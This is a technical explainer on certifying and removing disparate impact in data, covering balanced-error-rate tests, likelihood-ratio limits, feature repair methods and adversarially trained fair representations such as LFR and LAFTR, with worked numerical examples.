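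Menon and Williamson also prove a converse that does not depend on the selection rate. If a predictor has a BER of at most ε, the classifier built from it has a ratio of at most 2ε, because its gap is at least 1 − 2ε and dividing the gap by π1, which is at most 1, cannot make it smaller. So if the best BER is 0.4 or less, some classifier has disparate impact at the 0.8 threshold. If the best BER is between 0.4 and 0.5, it does not determine whether such a classifier exists. The feature splits 50–55 and 5–10 both have a best BER of 0.475, but the first never gives a ratio below 0.9 and the second allows 0.5.

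### A limit that holds at every selection rate

The two features differ in their likelihood ratios, meaning how many times more common a value is in one group than in the other. The ratio is 2 for a value found in 10% of group 1 and 5% of group 0, but 1.1 for a value found in 55% of group 1 and 50% of group 0.

Let m be the smallest value of p0(z)/p1(z) over all z. Then p0(z) ≥ m·p1(z) for every z, and adding this up over the people a classifier selects gives π0 ≥ m·π1. So no classifier has a ratio π0/π1 below m, whatever its selection rate. A classifier that selects only people with the value where the minimum occurs has a ratio of exactly m. Therefore π0/π1 stays above 0.8 for every classifier if and only if every value of z is less than 1.25 times as common in group 1 as in group 0. Protecting group 1 as well requires the same condition with the groups swapped.

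*Provably Fair Representations* gives this limit in terms of η, the largest value of Pr(S = 1 | Z = z):

π0/π1 ≥ Pr(S = 1)·(1 − η) / (Pr(S = 0)·η)

In the earlier example, 90% of the 1,000 applicants belong to group 1, and cell 3 has the highest share of group 1, at 450 out of 470. The formula gives 0.4, which is the ratio for "select cell 3". *Provably Fair Representations* also points out that a high BER for every classifier is not enough to keep the ratio close to 1. For example, a rule that selects one in a thousand members of group 1 and nobody from group 0 has a BER of 0.4995 but a ratio of 0.

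Information theorists call the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio the Rényi divergence of order infinity. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states that the largest ratio of probabilities over all events equals the largest likelihood ratio, which generalizes the argument above. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) extends this result from events to all non-negative functions of the data, so the same limit applies to lotteries.

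This condition is much stricter than a small predictability bound, as two bell curves show. Suppose test scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and group 1's mean is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. The predictability bound is only 0.04. An employer selects everyone above a cut-off:

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above group 0's mean | π0 | π1 | Gap | Ratio |
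|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.040 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.184 | 0.025 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0287 | 0.006 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.72 |

As the cut-off rises, the gap shrinks almost to zero while the ratio keeps getting worse. A formula in van Erven and Harremoës (2012), *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, implies that the divergence of order infinity between two normal distributions is infinite whenever their means differ and their spreads are equal, so the ratio has no positive lower bound. A selective enough employer can therefore break the four-fifths rule however small the difference in means.

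Processing the data cannot raise the largest likelihood ratio, as van Erven and Harremoës prove for Rényi divergences of every order up to infinity. But a transformation that lowers the predictability bound may leave the likelihood ratio unchanged. For example, randomly blanking half the records halved the bound for the three cells, but an employer can still select the applicants whose records show cell 3. They make up 10% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, so the ratio of these selection rates is still 0.4.

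If the owner instead overwrites some records with a cell drawn at random from the three, the likelihood ratios fall because the employer can't tell real entries from random ones. But raising the ratio for cell 3 to 0.8 requires overwriting three-quarters of all records. Cell 3 then holds 30% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1.

The likelihood-ratio condition closely resembles one used in privacy research. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) extends the four-fifths rule to every outcome and every pair of groups, including intersections such as Black women. Its criterion, differential fairness, requires that for each outcome, the ratio of any two groups' probabilities lie between e^−ε and e^ε. This has the same form as a generalisation of differential privacy, with group membership as the secret. (This ε is unrelated to the one in Feldman and colleagues'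 definitions.) *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) also writes the four-fifths rule as a privacy-style limit, with e^−ε = 0.8, or ε ≈ 0.22.

Covering every outcome matters because groups with similar selection rates can have very different rejection rates. For example, selection rates of 0.95 and 0.99 have a ratio of 0.96, but the first group's rejection rate is five times the second's. Both papers apply their criteria to the outputs of one decision system. If the data satisfy the likelihood-ratio limit in both directions, every system that works from those data also satisfies it for both acceptances and rejections.

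### An exact test with unequal weights

Bob can also get rid of β by changing how he scores a predictor. Menon and Williamson show that if errors on the two groups get unequal weights, which depend on τ, a limit on the ratio becomes a limit on the weighted error. For τ = 0.8 the weights are 5/9 for errors on group 0 and 4/9 for errors on group 1, and a classifier's ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when

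(5/9)·π0 + (4/9)·(1 − π1) ≥ 4/9

Rearranging this gives 5π0 ≥ 4π1. A predictor that guesses "group 0" for everyone has a weighted error of 4/9. So some classifier's ratio is below 0.8 if and only if some predictor has a lower weighted error than that constant guess.

For the 50–55 feature, guessing "group 1" when Z = 1 scores 0.478, which is worse than the constant guess's 4/9 (about 0.444), and no other guess that uses Z beats the constant. For the 5–10 feature, the same guess scores 0.428, which is better than the constant and so reveals the disparate impact. This is the "if and only if" intended in the original theorem, apart from how a ratio of exactly 0.8 is treated. In practice, the improvement over the constant guess may be tiny. For a rule that selects one in a thousand members of group 1 and nobody from group 0, it is only 0.0004.

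### The certification test

In Feldman and colleagues' own test, Bob trains a model to predict S from Z, measures its BER and estimates β from the data. If the BER is above 1/2 − β/8, he certifies the data as free from disparate impact.

The model is an adapted support vector machine. A standard support vector machine separates two classes with a linear boundary and penalises training examples that fall on the wrong side or too close to it. It counts every example equally, so the larger group dominates. The adapted version weights each example by n/(2n_j), where n is the number of people and n_j is the size of the person's own group. With 100 people in group 0 and 900 in group 1, the weights are 5 and 0.56, so an error on group 0 counts nine times as much as one on group 1.

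Minimising BER exactly in this way is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The certification procedure therefore minimises the hinge loss, a standard substitute that grows steadily as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. The trained model may then have a higher BER than the best predictor, in which case Bob would be too ready to certify the data.

Estimating β causes a separate problem, because the certificate is supposed to cover any outcome but β comes from the outcomes in the existing data. The theorem covers only classifiers that select group 0 at rate β or higher. For the 5–10 feature, suppose half of group 0 has a positive outcome in the existing data, so that β = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4375. The best BER is 0.475, so Bob issues the certificate, but a later employer who selects only people with the feature has a ratio of 0.5. Feldman and colleagues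 recommend using the low end of the plausible range when β is uncertain. Similarly, it would help here if Bob used the lowest selection rate he expects from any later user.

### What the experiment found

Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three data sets:

| Data set | Records | Sensitive attribute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci (firefighters' promotion exam) | 118 | White or non-white | Combined score of at least 70% |
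| German Credit | 1,000 | Age, split at 25 | Good or bad credit |
| Adult (US census records) | 48,842 | Gender | Income above or below $50,000 |

They chose the age split for German Credit because earlier research had found that it allowed the most discrimination. They used 21 versions of each data set, the original and 20 with features altered to different degrees to make the groups more alike.

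They used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. On every version, each classifier predicted the sensitive attribute, which gave a BER, and the outcome, which gave a selection-rate ratio on test data. They then plotted the ratio against BER and marked the threshold 1/2 − β/8 for each data set.

If the theorem and the test work, every point with a BER above the threshold should have a ratio above 0.8. Nearly all did, and the few exceptions had a BER just over the threshold and a ratio just under 0.8. Feldman and colleagues attribute these exceptions to error in the measured β. Other possible causes are that the predictors were not optimal and that the outcome classifiers' selection rates did not match β. For Ricci, sampling noise must also be large. The test set was a third of 118 people, or about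 39, and if each group had about 20 people, one different decision would move a selection rate by five percentage points.

Many points had a BER below the threshold and a ratio well above 0.8. These points do not contradict the test, because each shows a single classifier and the test concerns the worst classifier the data allow. Feldman and colleagues report that every version of the data below the threshold had at least one classifier with a ratio close to or below 0.8. The converse is false in general but held here, which suggests that none of these versions had the 50–55 kind of data.

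The experiment did not test the hardest case for the certificate. All three classifiers weighted the two outcomes equally, and none was designed to select only a small share of people.

The BER values in the plot depend on the predictor used to measure them. For some altered versions of Adult, naive Bayes predicted gender no better than chance, so the points formed a vertical line at a BER of 0.5, but the ratio for income predictions still varied. Feldman and colleagues explain that BER cannot rise above 0.5, while the ratio can go on improving. But if no predictor could have achieved a BER below 0.5, the two groups' data would have had identical distributions, and every classifier's ratio would have been 1. With so many records, chance is unlikely to explain the variation. Naive Bayes probably missed information about gender that remained in the data and affected the income predictions.

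## Deleting the column and repairing the features

The simplest way to remove sensitive information is to delete the column that records it. While S is among the features, the predictability bound is 1. Deleting S lowers the bound to the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of the remaining features. That distance may still be large, because every proxy for S remains among the features.

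### What the other columns reveal

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues deleted sex and marital status from the Adult census data and measured how well models trained on the other columns could predict sex. They repeated the test after also deleting age, race and every column whose correlation with a sensitive attribute exceeded 0.35. This left six columns: education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses.

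The table shows the results for gradient-boosted decision trees. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 score and the share of men, which is 68%.

| Columns kept | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap the columns allow, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except sex and marital status | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Six weakly correlated columns | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

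The six columns allow an employer to select men and women at rates 42 percentage points apart, even though the accuracy of 0.74 is only 0.06 higher than the 0.68 from always guessing "male".

The relationship column in the larger set is an obvious proxy for sex, since its values include "husband" and "wife". *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that flags a feature if any of its values is heavily concentrated in one group, and it flags this column on both values. Deleting such columns helps, but the second row of the table shows how much information about sex can remain when no single column is strongly correlated with it. Sharma uses the term "complex proxy" for a set of features that reveals the group only in combination.

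These figures describe what is possible with the data, but in practice ordinary classifiers often behave much the same with or without the sensitive column. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compares several algorithms on the Adult dataset and finds that deleting the sex column leaves both accuracy and the selection-rate ratio almost unchanged.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), deleting the sensitive attribute had mixed results across four policy settings. It reduced disparities somewhat in school crowdfunding and student outcomes, and had no effect in housing safety. In a project on the mental health of jail inmates, deleting race made the models slightly less fair on average. One possible reason is that a model with access to the attribute can learn patterns specific to the disadvantaged group and so make fewer mistakes about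 its members.

### Repairing one feature at a time

Feldman and colleagues proposed changing the values of the features so that their distributions match across groups. They call this repair. It handles one numerical column at a time, in three steps:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group with a value no higher than theirs.
2. Look up the value at that rank in each group.
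3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.

Their illustration uses invented test scores. Women's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 550 and standard deviation 100, and men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50. A woman two standard deviations above her group's mean scores 750, and a man in the same position scores 500. Both are at about the 98th percentile of their group, so both receive the midpoint, 625. Doing this at every rank gives both groups a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

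Before the repair, the best guess is "man" for scores between about 229 and 471 and "woman" for all others, and the predictability bound is about 0.71. The repair makes the two distributions identical, which reduces the bound to 0.

The repair preserves the order of people within each group, so an employer can still find the strongest women and the strongest men, but it changes the order between groups. For example, a woman with a score of 500, half a standard deviation below the women's mean, receives 437.5, while a man with the same score receives 625.

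Feldman and colleagues prove that, for a single column, the repaired values carry no information about the group and preserve each group's internal order. They also prove that the median minimises the total earthmover distance to the groups' original distributions. This distance is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves, so a small value means the repair changed the data little.

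With two groups, any point between the two values gives the same total distance, so the midpoint is no better than the others. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) uses squared distances instead, which makes an average of the groups' distributions the unique target. It also argues that using an average is better than imposing the privileged group's distribution on everyone else.

The procedure assumes that values are spread out enough to rank. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, point out that it doesn't usefully change a yes-or-no feature, because everyone with a 1 receives the same new value and so does everyone with a 0. They solve this with random ranks. For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and 50% of group 0 and 55% of group 1 have a feature. People without the feature occupy ranks 0 to 0.5 in group 0 and ranks 0 to 0.45 in group 1.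 Each person draws a random rank from the range for their value, and everyone above 0.475 is recorded as having the feature. This adds the feature to 5% of the people in group 0 who lacked it and removes it from about 4.5% of those in group 1 who had it, so both groups end up at 52.5%.

### Moving only part of the way

Full repair may remove information that a classifier needs, so Feldman and colleagues also offer two versions of partial repair. A setting λ runs from 0, which leaves the data unchanged, to 1, which is full repair.

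Geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the distance to its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. The predictability bound for the test scores falls from 0.71 to about 0.40.

Combinatorial repair moves a value toward the median through the ordered list of the groups' values at the same rank. Suppose five groups have the values 400, 450, 500, 600 and 750 at some rank, so the median is 500, in third place. At λ = 0.5, a person with 750 moves from fifth place to fourth and receives 600, whereas geometric repair would give 625. Combinatorial repair uses only values already on the list, but it can reverse the order of two members of the same group.

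Neither geometric nor combinatorial repair has a proven limit on how well anyone can predict the group. Feldman and colleagues prove that geometric repair preserves the order within each group and moves each group exactly a fraction λ of the earthmover distance to the target. They only conjecture that fairness increases steadily with λ under combinatorial repair.

An example from del Barrio and colleagues shows that the predictability bound can be large even when the earthmover distance is small. Group 0's values are spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5, and group 1's between −5.5 and −4.5. Full repair puts both groups between −0.5 and 0.5. But at λ = 0.9, group 0 lies between 0 and 1 and group 1 between −1 and 0, so everyone's group can be predicted from the sign and the bound is still 1. At λ = 0.95, the bound is 0.5.

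Del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose random repair, which fully repairs each person's record with probability λ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They prove that the bound is then at most 1 − λ. More precisely, it is (1 − λ) times the original bound, because the repaired records have the same distribution in both groups. At λ = 0.9, the bound in the example falls from 1 to 0.1.

Random repair protects the selection-rate ratio much less, for the same reason that randomly blanking cells does. An employer who selects only people with values above 4.5 still takes the unrepaired tenth of group 0 and nobody from group 1.

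For ordinary classifiers on Adult, random repair did better than geometric repair. To bring the confidence interval for a logistic regression's ratio up to the 0.8 level, del Barrio and colleagues needed λ = 0.3 with random repair, which gave an error rate of 20.7%, and λ = 0.55 with geometric repair, which gave 21.4%. For random forests, λ = 0.5 was enough with either method, but the error rate was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with geometric repair.

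### Results on Adult and German Credit

Feldman and colleagues measured the cost of their repair by its effect on utility, which they define as one minus the balanced error rate for the outcome label. A utility of 50% is chance. They trained a support vector machine on each version of the data:

| Data set | Repaired for | Utility before repair | Utility after full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | about 74% | about 72% |
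| German Credit | Age | about 72% | about 50% |

The repair therefore reduced utility only slightly on Adult but made the credit predictions useless on German Credit. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the credit decisions themselves. A difference in base rates does not explain it, because the gap between the two groups is smaller in German Credit (0.15) than in Adult (0.20), according to Cornacchia and colleagues. Another possible cause is the small size of the German Credit dataset. The procedure divides each column into as many rank buckets as the smallest group has members, and the younger group in German Credit has only about 190 people, so the repair is coarser and noisier.

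The Adult figure was also measured on a reduced data set. The repair needs ordered values, so Feldman and colleagues first deleted all unordered categorical columns, which would include occupation and the revealing relationship column. The fall from 74% to 72% does not include any accuracy lost through that deletion.

They report higher accuracy than earlier fairness methods at any given level of fairness. But the repair does not account for all of this advantage. Even before any repair, their logistic regression was both fairer and more accurate than the earlier baseline, perhaps because they weighted the two outcome classes equally.

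Some partially repaired versions produced a ratio above 1, meaning the classifier selected the protected group at a higher rate than the majority. Feldman and colleagues count these versions as unfair to the majority.

To repair Adult for race and sex together, they ranked people within four groups: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race alone and for sex alone, rather than their sum. They attribute this partly to the size of Adult, which leaves enough people in each group. Their fairness score was the average of three ratios, each comparing one of the other groups with white men. An average can hide a badly treated group, since ratios of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 average to 0.8.

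### Matching columns with different combinations

The proof that repair removes all information about the group applies only to a single column. Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately, so two repaired columns together can still reveal information about the group that neither reveals alone.

Suppose two repaired features both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in both groups. Their correlation is +0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0. Further repair would change nothing, because each column already has the same distribution in both groups. But members of group 1 tend to be high on both features or low on both, while members of group 0 tend to be high on one and low on the other. So guess "group 1" if the two signs agree and "group 0" if they differ. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the signs agree with probability

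½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The probability that the signs agree is about 0.80 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.20 for ρ = −0.8. The guess is therefore right for about 80% of each group, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.80. An employer who selects the people whose signs agree has a parity gap of about 0.59. No other rule has a larger gap, because the signs agree for exactly the values that are more common in group 1.

A more ordinary policy than hiring by sign agreement also produces a large gap. Suppose the employer adds the two features and selects everyone with a total above 1. The total varies much more in group 1, where the features reinforce each other, than in group 0, where they tend to cancel. About 30% of group 1 and 6% of group 0 are selected, so the gap is 0.24 and the selection-rate ratio is 0.19.

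Johndrow and Lum call column-by-column repair "insufficient to guarantee" independent predictions, though they say it worked well on the data sets Feldman and colleagues tried. To demonstrate the failure, they simulated 10,000 people with two features. The second feature rises with the first far more steeply in one group than in the other. After they repaired each feature separately, a linear regression still gave that group many more very high predictions, through the same mechanism as in the sum of two features. When they repaired the features jointly, the two groups' predictions had nearly the same distribution.

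Column-by-column repair may also explain why, in the certification experiment, naive Bayes predicted sex no better than chance from some altered versions of Adult. Naive Bayes ignores combinations of features and uses only the distribution of each column, which repair makes equal for men and women. An auditor who tests repaired data with naive Bayes will therefore tend to conclude that the data don't reveal sex, even if combinations of features still do.

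Removing correlations has a similar weakness. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a method that adjusts each feature linearly to reduce its correlation with the sensitive attribute. They warn that a complex model can still infer the attribute through non-linear relationships. This method would change nothing in the example above, because neither feature is correlated with the group.

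### Repairing the joint distribution

Johndrow and Lum repair features in sequence. They adjust the first feature for the group, then the second for the group and the repaired first feature, and so on. Each person is now ranked among people in the same group who have the same values on the features already repaired.

In the example with correlations of ±0.8, the repair leaves the first feature unchanged. Among people whose first feature is 1, the second has mean 0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both. If a person's second feature is also 1, its repaired value is the number of standard deviations it lies above that mean for their group, which is 0.33 in group 1 and 3 in group 0. After this step, the two features are independent in both groups, and the predictability bound is 0.

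The chain's accuracy depends on the estimates of these conditional distributions, which become harder to make with each added feature. Johndrow and Lum fitted a separate regression model for nearly every feature and advise against automating the process. They applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would be re-arrested within two years. When they only deleted race, the model gave Black defendants far more predictions above 50% than it gave other defendants. When they repaired all six features, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across races. The AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who was re-arrested above a random person who was not, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. They checked the repaired features in pairs, which would not detect information about race that appears only when three or more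 features are combined.

Del Barrio and colleagues repair all numerical features at once with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement, measured here by the squared distance each record moves. They move both groups to their Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution that requires the least movement on average from the two. For a single feature, the barycenter averages the groups' values at each rank, as in the test-score example.

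With the ±0.8 correlations and groups of equal size, the barycenter is a round cloud in which the features are independent. The transport compresses each group along its long axis and stretches it along its short one. A person at (1, 1) moves to about (0.67, 0.67) if they are in group 1 and to (2, 2) if they are in group 0. The transport treats the two features alike, unlike the chain.

Real samples complicate the transport, because groups of different sizes don't match one to one. If each record moves to the average of its destinations, the two repaired groups are not quite the same. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore split each record into several weighted copies, one for each destination, which makes the repaired groups identical. They compared the methods on five numerical columns of Adult, applying classifiers trained on the original data to a repaired test sample:

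| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Column by column | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Joint, one new record each | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Splitting the records gave the best fairness and the lowest error of the three repairs. But the ratio is exactly 1 because the method makes the two halves of the test sample identical, so it is not evidence about people outside that sample. The copies of one person may also receive different decisions, and an employer would then have to choose one, for example by lottery.

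Repairing each column separately came close to parity here, which suggests that the two classifiers used little information about the group from combinations of these five columns. A model trained to predict the group might have extracted more.

Later work makes transport usable beyond the original sample. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends the repair to new individuals by interpolating between people already in the sample. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) learns the transport from a small research data set and applies it to a larger archive. This transport moves both groups an equal distance but acts on a single numerical feature, so the groups can still differ in their combinations of features. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) addresses research data that under-represent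 some groups. It measures fairness by comparing whole distributions, so the score does not depend on any particular classifier.

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) computes barycenters by gradually moving a set of points and tests the resulting repairs on data sets including Adult and COMPAS, which contains criminal risk scores. Aligning the features and the outcome label together gave better average performance than aligning the features alone. But a map that requires the label cannot be applied directly to a new applicant, whose outcome is still unknown.

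### Knowing the group at decision time

To repair a new applicant's record, the employer must know which group the applicant belongs to. In the test-score example, a score of 500 becomes 625 for a man and 437.5 for a woman. Feldman and colleagues delete the sensitive attribute from the classifier's features, but their repair step still uses it, as do the chained and transport methods. Whether US law permits an employer to adjust applicants' scores by sex is a separate question.

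The employer also needs the information to be correct. A woman with a score of 500 who reports that she is a man gains 187.5 points.

Sharma proposes an adjuster that needs to know each person's group only during training. It adds a correction, calculated from the person's other features, to a proxy feature. Training penalises any band of adjusted values in which one group is heavily concentrated. In Californian census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with about 12% of everyone. One version of the adjuster lowered the highest concentration in the education feature from 29% to 16%, and kept about three-quarters of what that feature added to income predictions.

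Adjusting a feature with a correction calculated from other features does not lower the predictability bound, because the buyer receives those other features too. Anyone who knows the formula can recalculate the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. The best predictor of the group from all the features is therefore exactly as accurate as before, even if the adjusted column reveals little or nothing about the group by itself.

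## Training representations that hide the attribute

Repair methods follow a fixed recipe, such as matching ranks within groups, but the owner can instead learn the transformation from data. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns a person's original features X into a representation Z, and the owner releases only Z. Training adjusts the encoder to bring the two groups' distributions of Z closer together while keeping Z useful. Ideally, training would minimise the predictability bound itself, but nobody can calculate that exactly for a neural network's output, so each method minimises a substitute. The choice of substitute determines what the owner can promise about later classifiers.

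### Prototypes shared by both groups

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced the approach. Their method, LFR, places a number of prototypes, which are invented example people, among the real ones. Each person receives a probability for every prototype. Nearer prototypes get higher probabilities, and a person's probabilities add up to 1. Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

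- the parity term, which takes each prototype's average probability in the two groups and adds up the absolute differences
- the reconstruction error, which is large if a person's mix of prototypes resembles the person poorly
- the prediction error for the true label, where each prototype has a score and a person's prediction is the weighted average of these scores

If the owner draws one prototype for each person according to these probabilities and releases only the prototype's number, the prototypes are cells and half the parity term equals the predictability bound. When the parity term is 0, no buyer can produce a parity gap.

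That guarantee no longer holds if the owner releases the probabilities themselves. Zemel and colleagues prove that a parity term of 0 gives both groups the same average prediction, but only for classifiers that are linear in the probabilities. With two prototypes, for example, everyone in group 0 could have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half of group 1 has 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half has 0.1 and 0.9. The averages match, so the parity term is 0, but a buyer who selects everyone with unequal probabilities selects all of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

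LFR representations leak the sensitive attribute in practice. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, trained a random forest to predict sex from an LFR representation of the Adult census data. It was right for 98% of people, whereas always guessing "male" would be right for about 67%. Predicting income from the same representation gave a parity gap of 0.07 with logistic regression and 0.16 with a random forest. One possible cause is that LFR may measure distance to the prototypes differently in each group, in which case the encoder takes S as an input and can encode it in Z.

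### An encoder trained against an adversary

Madras and colleagues put an attribute predictor in place of the parity term. Their model, LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations), has four neural networks:

- the encoder f turns X, and optionally S, into Z
- the classifier g predicts the true label from Z
- the decoder k reconstructs X from Z and S
- the adversary h guesses S from Z

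They share one objective:

L = a·(classification loss) + b·(reconstruction loss) + c·(2·BA(h) − 1)

The weights a, b and c set the balance between usefulness for one task, general usefulness and fairness. Training adjusts the encoder, classifier and decoder to lower L, and the adversary to raise it.

Training alternates between two steps. The first step updates the other three networks slightly to lower L while the adversary stays fixed. The second updates the adversary slightly to raise L while the other three stay fixed. Only the last term of L depends on the adversary, so this step improves its predictions of S. In the next round, the encoder changes Z to make those predictions less accurate. The decoder receives S directly, so Z doesn't have to store S for the reconstruction to succeed. When training ends, the owner keeps the encoder and discards the other networks.

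### Why the adversary's loss averages within groups

Networks learn by gradual adjustment, so the adversary must return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a firm guess. Madras and colleagues average its errors within each group and add the two averages. The last term of L then becomes the average score in group 1 minus the average score in group 0. Its maximum over all adversaries is the total variation distance. An encoder facing an optimal adversary therefore minimises the predictability bound itself.

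Earlier adversarial methods used cross-entropy, which penalises an adversary by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right group. The average runs over all people, so the larger group dominates. Madras and colleagues show the problem with a representation that is a single bit:

| Share of all people | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Group 1 | 3% | 2% |

Z is 1 for 40% of group 1 and 3.2% of group 0, so the predictability bound is 0.368. An adversary trained with cross-entropy learns that the probability of group 1 is 3.2% when Z is 0 and 40% when Z is 1. Both are below one half, so it predicts group 0 for everyone, and the gap estimated from its predictions is 0. An adversary trained with the group-averaged loss predicts group 1 whenever Z is 1, which gives the correct estimate of 0.368.

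This makes cross-entropy look somewhat worse than it is, because the encoder is trained on the adversary's loss, not its rounded guesses. The best possible cross-entropy is 0.167 here, compared with 0.199 for an adversary that ignores Z, so hiding S still raises the adversary's loss by 0.032. The size of this increase depends on group sizes. If the two groups were equal in size and the share of Z = 1 within each stayed the same, it would be 0.115. A cross-entropy penalty therefore gives the encoder a much weaker incentive to close the same gap when one group is small.

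The group-averaged loss has a practical drawback, which Madras and colleagues acknowledge: it can be difficult to optimise by gradients.

### The 2018 experiments

Madras and colleagues tested the encoder as a buyer would use it. They froze it, trained an ordinary classifier with no fairness constraint on the representations of new people, and measured accuracy and fairness on a held-out set. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, they repeated this for many values of the fairness weight. When they required a small parity gap, the group-averaged adversary gave higher accuracy than the cross-entropy one. At larger gaps the advantage was uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

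The transfer experiment is closer to the data owner's problem, since the encoder's training did not use the labels that the later classifiers predicted. The data were insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients, and the sensitive attribute was being older than 70. Ten new classifiers each predicted whether a patient had filed a claim for some medical condition. The fairness measure here is the equalized-odds gap, summed over the two true labels. The averages below come from the published figures for each condition:

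| What the new classifiers used | Average equalized-odds gap | Accuracy of a fresh age predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.26 | – |
| Representation with no fairness training | 0.24 | 0.787 |
| Representation from a classifier penalised for unfairness | 0.23 | 0.784 |
| Representation trained against an adversary that sees only predictions and labels | 0.25 | 0.787 |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 0.761 |

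LAFTR was the fairest in seven of the ten conditions and lost only slightly more accuracy than the other representations. According to Madras and colleagues, without the reconstruction term the adversary removes everything unrelated to the original label, which leaves little for new tasks.

The accuracy in the last column doesn't guarantee a small parity gap, even though it is close to the roughly 74% achieved by guessing "70 or under" for everyone. If 26% of patients are over 70, a predictor that is right 76.1% of the time has a parity gap between 0.08 and 0.68 when used as a decision rule. The published accuracy isn't enough to determine where in that range the gap lies.

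These were small networks, with one hidden layer of 8 units for Adult and 20 for the health data. The results show that the objective can work, but not how well it scales.

### When the adversary sees only the prediction

The fourth row of the table resembles the method in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). The adversary predicts S from the classifier's output, and for equalized odds it also receives the true label. At each step, the algorithm takes the change that would improve the classifier's predictions of the label, removes any part that would also help the adversary, and adds a change that increases the adversary's error.

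If an optimal adversary gains no information about S from the classifier's score, the score is independent of S, and so is any decision made by applying a cut-off to it. On the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues equalised the groups' error rates to within about 1%.

The guarantee does not extend to other classifiers, as the paper's toy example illustrates. Its data consist of S and a measurement u, which is one unit higher on average in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression bases its prediction on 0.7u + 0.7S. After adversarial training, the formula is roughly 0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6. The difference u − S has the same distribution in both groups, so this classifier has no parity gap at any cut-off. But it removes the gap by using S, which is still in the data, so another vendor can select everyone with S = 1.

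The health results show that this limitation also affects vendors who don't intend to discriminate. Classifiers for new conditions were barely fairer with the representation from the prediction-level adversary than with the original data. An employer that needs only one classifier may reasonably prefer the prediction-level adversary, since it constrains only the classifier the employer will use.

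### From mutual information to a gap

Some methods penalise the mutual information between Z and S instead. Mutual information, I, measures how much Z reduces the uncertainty about S. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and for two groups it lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69. Methods that use cross-entropy adversaries also belong in this category, because the difference between 0.199 and 0.167 in the one-bit example is the mutual information, 0.032 nats.

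A limit on I also limits the parity gap, although less directly. Let q0 and q1 be the two groups' shares of the population. As before, p0(z) and p1(z) are the shares of each group with the value z. The whole population then has the distribution m(z) = q0·p0(z) + q1·p1(z), and

I = q0·KL(p0, m) + q1·KL(p1, m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pinsker's inequality states that the divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance. Since m is a mixture of p0 and p1, its distance from p0 is q1·TV and its distance from p1 is q0·TV. Therefore

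I ≥ 2·q0·(q1·TV)² + 2·q1·(q0·TV)² = 2·q0·q1·TV²

The last step uses q0 + q1 = 1. No classifier's gap exceeds TV, so

gap ≤ √(I / (2·q0·q1))

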